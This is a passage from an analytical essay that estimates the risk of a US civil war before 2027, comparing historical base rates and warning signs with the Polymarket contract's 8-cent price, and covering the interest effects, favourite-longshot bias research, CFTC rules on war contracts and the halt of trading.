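| Attack on a national political figure | 1 in 8 | One third | 2.7 | 0.5% |
| Troops used against the elected government | 1 in 1,000 | Half | 500 | 50% |

The 50% in the last row is very rough because it is based on two events and a guess. With so few events, the true frequency could be as high as three in 1,000, which would make the ratio about 160 and the estimate about 24%. That is still more than a hundred times the starting point. Staying below 1% after a real split in the army would be a far worse mistake than going to 1% after the Kirk killing.

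Control of territory is a less reliable sign, because small groups sometimes hold a place for weeks. Armed activists of the American Indian Movement held Wounded Knee in South Dakota for 71 days in 1973, and an anti-government militia held a wildlife refuge in Oregon for about six weeks in 2016. In both cases the government could have retaken the site by force but chose to wait. Control of territory is strong evidence when the government tries to retake the place and fails.

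A rival government also needs some force behind it to be a strong warning of war. Catalonia's parliament declared independence in October 2017, the Spanish government took over the region's administration, and there was no fighting. In eastern Ukraine in April 2014, armed men backed by Russia seized public buildings and proclaimed republics, and the war that followed killed more than 4,000 people by the end of the year. In the United States, the seceding states had formed a government by early February 1861, so a forecaster who ignored the speeches of the 1850s and reacted only to that government would still have had two months' notice before the shooting began at Fort Sumter in April.

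The Spanish Civil War began with an army rising in July 1936, and there were almost no decisive signs beforehand. A forecaster who waits for such signs will sometimes get them too late to use.

Strong warning signs also don't always lead to civil war. A reader of Green's post named the Irish Home Rule crisis of 1912 to 1914 as the closest the United Kingdom came to one. Ulster Unionists raised a private army and imported German guns, with support from parts of the British army. It is hard to say whether the crisis should count as a false alarm, because the First World War interrupted it before it was clear whether it would end in fighting, and Ireland was at war within five years.

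### Once a crisis has begun

Rao's figures for crises between states show how much the first move matters. Of the crises since 1945, about a quarter involved no violence, a third brought minor clashes, a quarter brought serious clashes and 17% became full-scale wars. Rao breaks down the roughly 42% that reached serious clashes or worse by how the crisis began and what leaders thought was at stake.

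| Type of crisis | Reached serious clashes or full-scale war | Ratio relative to all crises |
|---|---|---|
| Began with violence | 61% | 2.2 |
| Began with verbal, political or economic acts | 23% | 0.4 |
| Began with non-violent military moves | 19% | 0.3 |
| Leaders saw the threat as existential | 69% | 3.1 |
| Lower stakes | 37% | 0.8 |

A violent opening is among the best clues about an international crisis, but its ratio is only about 2. Rao sensibly advises analysts to look for actions, such as troop movements, that an announcement alone cannot fake. In these figures, however, crises that began with mobilisations or shows of force escalated slightly less often than those that began with words, perhaps because governments sometimes mobilise to avoid fighting.

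These percentages describe disputes between governments that both have armies. In a domestic crisis, one side usually has to build an army first, so the percentages don't apply to civil war. The 61%, for example, is not the risk of civil war in a country where a gunman has killed a politician.

In Sambanis's regressions, onsets of armed conflict in Uppsala's data were about twice as common as onsets of war, which suggests that about half of internal armed conflicts became wars. The chance must be lower for a conflict that is still small, because that half includes conflicts that passed 1,000 deaths almost immediately. It should be lower still in a rich country, since neither the Northern Irish nor the Basque conflict reached 1,000 deaths in a year.

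A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of war at 10% or more once a named American group had killed or lost 25 people in a year of fighting the government. Starting from 0.2%, that would multiply the odds of war by at least 55. The Kirk killing involved one gunman and no fighting with the state, so it fell far short of that threshold.

### When the sceptics were too slow

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many European officials and analysts wrongly doubted that it would happen because they thought Russia would lose too much by invading. Russia had gathered well over 100,000 troops near the border, with field hospitals and blood supplies, and the American and British governments had said publicly that an invasion was coming. Ukraine's president asked foreign leaders not to spread panic. Some people treated the warning as discredited when 16 February, a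 date that news reports had given for the attack, passed quietly, but the invasion began eight days later.

Starting from Rao's 19% for crises that open with military moves, a forecaster needed a likelihood ratio of about 10 to reach 70%, and the evidence supported one that large. Armies do not often move blood supplies to a border for show, because blood spoils. The American warning was also quite unlike Musk's, because the government had secret intelligence, described a specific attack within a specific few weeks, and stood to look foolish if nothing happened. Governments seldom issue such warnings in peaceful years.

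Syria is the closer parallel for civil war. The Oslo model's forecast of under 0.05% was defensible at the start of 2011, but by July officers who had deserted had announced a Free Syrian Army. A split like that should change an estimate a lot, and anyone who still gave the old figure any weight had failed to update. The Red Cross did not describe the fighting as a civil war until July 2012, so a forecaster waiting for official agreement would have been a year late. A contract that depends on a consensus of reporting might also have been late.

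Prediction markets sometimes move before an event because some traders have inside information. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that betting on a US war with Iran surged on Polymarket about an hour before the strikes of February 2026. Francis (2026), in *Prediction Market Odds*, reported that large bets on unlikely military events win 52% of the time, which suggests leaks of classified information. If the market had priced such events at 20% beforehand, a large bet with a 52% success rate would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.

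A few hundred people know the date of a military strike in advance. Most civil wars have no set date for anyone to know, but people do plan coups and declarations of secession, so a sudden run of large purchases on a civil war contract would deserve attention if it came with reports of trouble in the army. Purchases made three hours after a widely reported killing are much weaker evidence, because the buyers probably know nothing that the sellers don't.

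## What the market price measures and how well such prices have done

In mid-March 2026, with 294 days left, a Yes share in "US civil war before 2027?" cost 8 cents. Based on the historical record, the chance of war in that period was between 0.1%, if the United States resembles other rich democracies, and 3.2%, if it belongs in Walter's high-risk group. The traders may have known something that the record leaves out. But the price also depends on how much money each side bets and how long that money is tied up, so a share can cost 8 cents when the risk is far below 8%.

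### Who was trading at 8 cents

Very little money backed the price. PolyPulse found $7,900 of standing offers and noted that the two accounts it tracked for their profitable records had put about $7,400 into the market, mostly on No. Struct lists five purchases of Yes among the market's last 25 entries. They totaled $27, and the largest was $10.

Nearly all of these last trades were at Yes prices between 7.3 and 8.8 cents. People buying Yes immediately paid about 8.8 cents and people selling it immediately received about 7.3, so the displayed 8% was roughly the midpoint. One trader bought 25 shares at 7.3 cents and sold them at 8.7, making 35 cents.

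Half of that gap is about 9% of the price. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found half-gaps of 6.5% to 9% among the least likely tenth of Polymarket contracts, roughly ten times as wide as on American shares. Dubach attributes this mainly to a shortage of people willing to post offers. Someone who offers to sell Yes at 8 cents risks 92 cents to gain 8, and may not be awake to withdraw the offer when alarming news breaks.

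Even in a busy market, a price may not equal the traders' average belief. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a simple model by the economist Charles Manski, in which each trader stakes everything on whichever side looks like the better bet. Every Yes share has a matching No share, so at a price of 8 cents the Yes holders have put up 8% of the money and the No holders 92%. That price can result from very different average beliefs, weighted by money. If the No holders all think war is impossible and the Yes holders all think its chance is exactly 8%, the average is 0.64%. If the Yes holders are all certain of war and the No holders all think its chance is just under 8%, the average is about 15%.

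Other economists have shown that the price equals the average belief if traders limit their bets in a certain way and their beliefs are spread evenly on either side of the average. The second condition is unlikely to hold for a civil war, because nobody can put the chance below zero while a few people put it at 30% or more.

### Eight per cent by 2027 and 3% by 2031

Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a second American civil war before 2031 at 3%. If the question about a war before 2027 covered the same event, its probability could not be higher, because any war that begins before 2027 also begins before 2031.

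The two questions are worded differently, but probably not differently enough to explain the gap between the two figures. Both figures could be right only if at most three in eight of the wars that would satisfy Polymarket's rules also satisfied those of Metaculus, and even that share assumes no risk at all from 2027 to 2030. If the risk were constant, an 8% chance in 294 days would grow to 39% by the start of 2031, and only one in 13 of those wars could meet the Metaculus conditions. The Metaculus conditions are not nearly that strict.

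The Metaculus figure dates from early 2025, about a year before the Polymarket price, so opinion could have changed in between. It would have had to change a great deal to explain the difference, since a steady risk that adds up to 3% by 2031 gives only about half a percent for the 294 days. The 727 Metaculus forecasters also disagreed with one another, and the middle range of their answers was 1% to 10%.

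The more important difference is that someone who thinks the forecast is too high can enter a lower number on Metaculus, but on Polymarket they have to leave money in the market until the question resolves, which could take most of a year.

### How interest raises the price of Yes

A sceptic can pay Polymarket one dollar for a pair of shares, one Yes and one No, and sell the Yes share for 8 cents. The remaining No share has then cost 92 cents, and it pays a dollar at the end of December unless there is a war. The profit would be 8 cents, or 8.7% in 294 days, which is about 11% a year.

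Suppose the sceptic could earn 5% a year elsewhere. No shares are then worth buying only if they are cheap enough to earn at least 5% as well. Even somebody certain that there will be no war would pay no more than 96.1 cents for No, and the price of Yes would stop falling at 3.9 cents. In general, the lowest price to which sceptics will push Yes is:

Yes price = 1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 + r)^T

p is the chance of war, r is the yearly return that the sceptics want and T is the time left in years, which is 294 ÷ 365, or 0.81. With a true risk of 0.5% and a required return of 5%, No is worth 0.995 ÷ 1.04, or 95.7 cents, so the price of Yes stops falling at 4.3 cents, more than three-quarters of which is interest.

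| True chance of war in 294 days | Yes price if sceptics want no return | If they want 5% a year | If they want 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (rich democracies) | 0.1 cents | 3.9 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 0.5% | 0.5 cents | 4.3 cents | 7.9 cents |
| 3.2% (Walter's group) | 3.2 cents | 6.9 cents | 10.4 cents |

A price of 8 cents fits a risk of 0.1% if sceptics want a return of about 11% a year, and a risk of 3.2% if they want 6.5%. Nobody can tell from the price which risk they believe in without knowing what return they want. They could reasonably want 10%, because their money sits for ten months in a cryptocurrency account on an exchange outside American regulation, where a hack, a shutdown or a wrong ruling on the outcome could wipe out years of interest.

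Interest explains why sceptics stop selling, but not why anyone buys. A Yes share and a No share together cost a dollar and pay back a dollar, so whatever No holders earn comes from Yes holders. If the true risk is 0.5%, people who buy Yes at 4.3 cents lose 88% of their money on average. The price stays there only while enough people accept that loss, knowingly or not, and with orders of $10 or less, few people are needed.

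The part of the price that comes from interest also shrinks as the deadline approaches. With 26 days left, a required return of 5% a year adds only about a third of a cent. The price of Yes may therefore fall over a year only because time has passed.

### Fees, rewards and reasons to buy Yes

Fees do not seem to have mattered in this market. Struct shows none, and AIBM's *Prediction Markets Landscape Scan* (2026) reports that few Polymarket markets charged any in 2025. On Kalshi, the fee for accepting an offer was 7% of P × (1 − P), where P is the price in dollars. For an 8-cent share, that is about half a cent, or 6% of the price.

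Polymarket has paid about 4% a year to people who hold shares in certain long-running markets, which could offset the interest they give up. If the civil war question had been one of those markets, sceptics who wanted 5% a year would have needed to earn only 1% from the price. If the true risk was 0.5%, they would have pushed the price of Yes down to about 1.3 cents.

The market's small size also limits how much effort anyone will put into correcting its price. A trader who managed to buy $4,000 of No at 92 cents would make about $350 by the end of the year if there was no war. That is little reward for reading the literature on civil war, and professional firms would not bother.

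Some people might pay more for a Yes share than it is worth on average because they want insurance, as homeowners do when they insure against fire. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Betting on Democracy* (2026) names hedging political risk as a potential benefit of election markets. If a dollar would be worth three times as much to someone during a civil war as it is now, a 0.5% risk of war would justify paying 1.5 cents for a share. But $10 of Yes shares would pay about $115, which is too little to protect a house or savings, so hedging is an unlikely motive for the purchases that Struct lists.

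Someone who buys Yes shares as insurance also runs the risk of not being paid. To collect during an American civil war, a holder would need a working internet connection, enough journalists to form a "wide consensus", and token holders willing to vote on any dispute. The payment would come in a digital currency designed to be worth one US dollar, and the dollar might have lost much of its value. If the chance of receiving usable money were one half, the 1.5 cents would fall to 0.75 cents.

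People can also buy Yes without expecting a war, hoping to sell at a higher price after the next frightening news story. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) gives some evidence that this can work. It follows a set of Polymarket shares that people bought for under 10 cents through bids they had posted themselves. A day later the shares were trading 7% higher on average, but buyers who held them to the end lost 36%.

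### What cheap shares have paid

Favourite-longshot bias is the tendency of unlikely outcomes to be priced above their true frequency. Researchers first described it at racetracks in the 1940s, and several 2026 studies test for it on Kalshi and Polymarket by comparing what people paid for shares with what the shares paid out.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts, from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent on them, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. The 19% loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain, because a few heavily traded questions dominate the total. When the researchers gave each question equal weight, the loss was 6.3%. When they grouped related questions, such as all the candidates in one election, and gave each group equal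 weight, purchases below 10 cents gained 4%.

Political questions showed a clearer bias. Cheap shares lost 16% when every question was weighted equally and 46% when every dollar was weighted equally, and neither confidence interval included zero. If an 8-cent share lost money at these rates, its event would happen between 4.3% and 6.7% of the time.

The quarter of cheap purchases made in markets with the most prior trading lost 29%, compared with 4% to 7% in the other three quarters. The shortage of offers that Dubach describes can explain part of the bias, because buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31%, while those who posted their own offer and waited lost 3.5%, with each question weighted equally. But with each dollar weighted equally, the buyers who waited lost 18%, nearly as much as those who accepted a seller's price.

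Some accounts habitually bought cheap shares. The tenth of accounts with the strongest preference for them made 27% of the following month's purchases of cheap shares, and 30% of those accounts were still in the top tenth six months later. They lost money at about the same rate as other buyers of cheap shares.

Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. At such prices, a small pricing error can cause a large loss. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% on average. For political contracts, the researchers estimated with a regression that a price of 8 cents is about 1.7 points too high, which implies a true frequency of about 6.3%.

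They think modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances are together enough to produce this pattern. Interest cannot be the cause, since it adds barely a tenth of a cent over ten days.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. Traders who post offers on both sides earn enough from this to cover their losses to better-informed customers. The civil war question seems to be this kind of market, with a Yes outcome that is more dramatic than No.

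### Distant deadlines

Prices tend to be less accurate when the deadline is far away. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that unlikely outcomes on InTrade, an earlier prediction market, were overpriced well before the close but not shortly before it. Page and Clemen suggested the interest argument as the reason.

The largest test is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted a curve that turns prices into observed frequencies. Leaving out a term for any general lean towards Yes or No, it is:

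true odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

If b is 1, prices are accurate. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50%, so unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Across all subjects on Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before the close, when it was 1.73 for politics. On Polymarket, the average for politics was 1.45.

A price of 8 cents implies odds of 0.087. Raising those odds to the power 1.73 gives 0.0146, or a probability of 1.4%. Using Polymarket's exponent of 1.45 instead gives a probability of 2.8%.

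| Source of the correction | Sample | What an 8-cent political share has meant |
|---|---|---|
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, each question equal | Polymarket, all purchases under 10 cents | 6.7% |
| Bürgi and colleagues | Kalshi, last ten days of trading | 6.3% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, each dollar equal | Polymarket, all purchases under 10 cents | 4.3% |
| Le | Polymarket, average over most times to the close | 2.8% |
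| Le | Kalshi, more than a month before the close | 1.4% |

Only Le's Kalshi figure comes specifically from distant deadlines, so it may be the best match for a question with 294 days to run. It is less precise than one might expect from 353 million trades, because many trades concern the same contract and many contracts concern the same election, so the errors are shared. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error grew about fiftyfold. Interest cannot explain all of Le's result, because b was already 1.83 for political contracts less than a week from closing, when interest is negligible. Le suggests that strong convictions on both sides may keep political prices too close to the middle.

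Prediction markets may still be useful. Investment Officer quotes Felix Reichenbach of the Technical University of Berlin, who has studied Polymarket with Martin Walther, as saying that the markets could have "practical value for investors". It also reports that a growing body of research finds that prices often behave like serious forecasts. In Le's data, sports prices were nearly accurate in the last week before the close, but too close to 50% when the close was more than a month away. Political prices were the least accurate of the six subjects on Kalshi.

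All five corrected figures are probably still too high for the civil war question. They are averages over political contracts, many of them about elections and appointments, where polls and insiders' knowledge give traders a basis for pricing a contract at 8 cents rather than 2. Hardly any such information exists about a civil war. Giving equal weight to Le's 2.8% for Polymarket and the 0.1% from rich democracies, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, produces an estimate of about 0.5%.

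### Why a run of No outcomes proves little

Every question about an American or British civil war that has reached its deadline has resolved No. These include the Metaculus question that closed in 2021, Polymarket's questions about Britain in 2024 and the United States in 2025, and Manifold's question about the United States in 2025. People who put the risk at 0.1%, 1% or 5% can all cite this record as support.

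Metaculus's scores for these forecasts differ little unless a war begins, and none has. A forecaster scores 0 for saying 50% and 100 for being certain of the right answer. On the 2021 question, the community forecast scored 98.0. A constant forecast of 5% would have scored about 93, and one of 0.1% would have scored 99.9. If a war had begun, constant forecasts of 5%, 1% and 0.1% would have scored about −330, −560 and −900.

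Bayes' rule gives the number of No outcomes needed to separate them. After n independent questions that all end in No, the likelihood ratio in favour of a forecaster who said 1% each time, against one who said 5%, is:

(0.99 ÷ 0.95)^n

The likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1 only after 73 No outcomes. The four questions so far give a ratio of 1.18, which overstates the evidence because two of them covered the same country in the same year. Favouring a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by 20 to 1 takes more than 330 No outcomes. The market price is much higher and so easier to test, since 37 No outcomes would favour a forecast of 0.1% over one of 8% by the same ratio.

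A single Yes multiplies the odds in favour of the 5% forecaster over the 1% forecaster by five, which offsets 39 No outcomes. If the questions are annual, one Yes could erase most of a lead that the 1% forecaster had built over decades.

Pooling many questions about rare events gives an answer sooner. A forecaster could collect 73 questions about coups, invasions, assassinations and secessions, each priced near 5%. If the prices were right, between three and four of the events should happen, and there would be a 2.4% chance of seeing none. If the true frequency were 1%, that chance would be 48%. The result would show whether traders tend to overprice political disasters, and the forecaster could reasonably apply the same correction to a civil war.

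The questions have to be about separate events. Ten contracts with different deadlines for one invasion amount to little more than one test. Whether Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found a loss or a profit depended on whether they grouped related questions. Researchers also have to choose the questions before anybody knows the outcomes, because people remember disasters that happened better than those that didn't.

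A more direct test would be to run a market on the same civil war question for every country each year. If about 160 countries were at peace, the worldwide rate of 1.9% would produce about three new wars a year, or some 15 over five years, to compare with the prices. The comparison would show whether traders could tell a country with a 4% risk from one with a 0.1% risk, though it would not prove that the American price was right.

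### The rules on war contracts

Regulated American exchanges could not easily run such a test. US law allows the CFTC to bar a contract if it "involves" one of five activities (unlawful acts, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming) and listing it would be contrary to the public interest. According to the law firm Cahill, the CFTC implemented this in 2011 through Regulation 40.11, which banned contracts in all five categories without defining them or requiring the public-interest judgement. Nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

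The CFTC changed its approach in 2026. In February it withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have banned election contracts. According to *Game Plan or Game Changer*, an analysis by the law firm Katten, CFTC staff reminded exchanges on 12 March that the agency could still bar contracts involving war. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the agency published the proposal for case-by-case judgements in June and approved the final version, which amends Regulation 40.11 and adds an appendix, on 4 December.

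*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes the change as replacing blanket bans with a two-step test. This brings the regulation closer to the law, which lets the CFTC block a contract only if it involves a listed activity and is against the public interest. EconoTimes reports that war remains one of the five listed activities and that the CFTC can still block contracts. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), so it cannot apply before February 2027.

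Kalshi is unlikely to list a civil war contract under the new test. According to the June proposal, contracts on war are expected to fail it, and Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said in February that "regulated prediction markets are not allowed to do war markets." Polymarket's main exchange is offshore, and only its newer American app has to follow the same rules as Kalshi. The Council on Foreign Relations wants the US government to press offshore exchanges to adopt American standards.

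The restrictions probably make the market price for civil war less accurate. They keep the question off the exchanges where professional firms could most easily sell overpriced Yes shares, and leave it to a few hundred people on an offshore site. Supporters of the restrictions could reply that an accurate price matters little if the market gives someone a reason to start the violence or to trade on military secrets.

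Polymarket has also removed some questions itself. On 3 March 2026 it listed one on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by various dates, and posted on X that the market showed a 22% chance for the year. It removed the question within hours. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported a volume of at least $650,000, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* pointed out that Polymarket had archived the page rather than only closing the betting, which is unusual. Whether 22% was reasonable depends on what the question counted. Five of the 25 years from 2001 to 2025 had a known nuclear test, all by North Korea, so 22% was close to the historical rate if tests counted, but far above it if only attacks counted, since there have been none since 1945.

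The company kept offering war contracts. Bloomberg Law's *War Bets Expand on Prediction Markets as DC Backlash Mounts* (2026) counted more than a dozen new ones on the Iran conflict in the same few days. In April, Rogelberg's *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* (2026) reported that the company had removed another contract, this time with an apology.

### The end of trading

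Trading in "US civil war before 2027?" seems to have stopped around the middle of March, since the newest trades on Struct's page were three months old when it was copied on 10 June. In the last trade, the holder of 53 Yes shares sold at 2 cents and the holder of 53 No shares sold at 98 cents. The Yes holder, who had paid 7.9 cents a share, received $1.06. The trade cut the last price by about three-quarters, but it is weak evidence about the risk of war, because it was one person leaving a market with few buyers left.

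Struct gives no reason for the halt. A decision by Polymarket is more likely than a loss of interest among traders, since the 2025 version of the question kept trading at 0.1 to 0.2 cents until it ended, and Struct was still recording trades in other markets in June. The only evidence pointing to Polymarket is the timing. The halt came within about two weeks of the nuclear question's removal and close to the date of the CFTC staff's reminder about war contracts. Polymarket does not seem to have announced anything.

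On 5 December 2026, 26 days before the deadline, no civil war had begun. Even at Walter's rate of 4% a year, the chance of one starting in the remaining time was about 0.3%. Anyone who bought No at 92 cents in March and still holds it will almost certainly receive a dollar.
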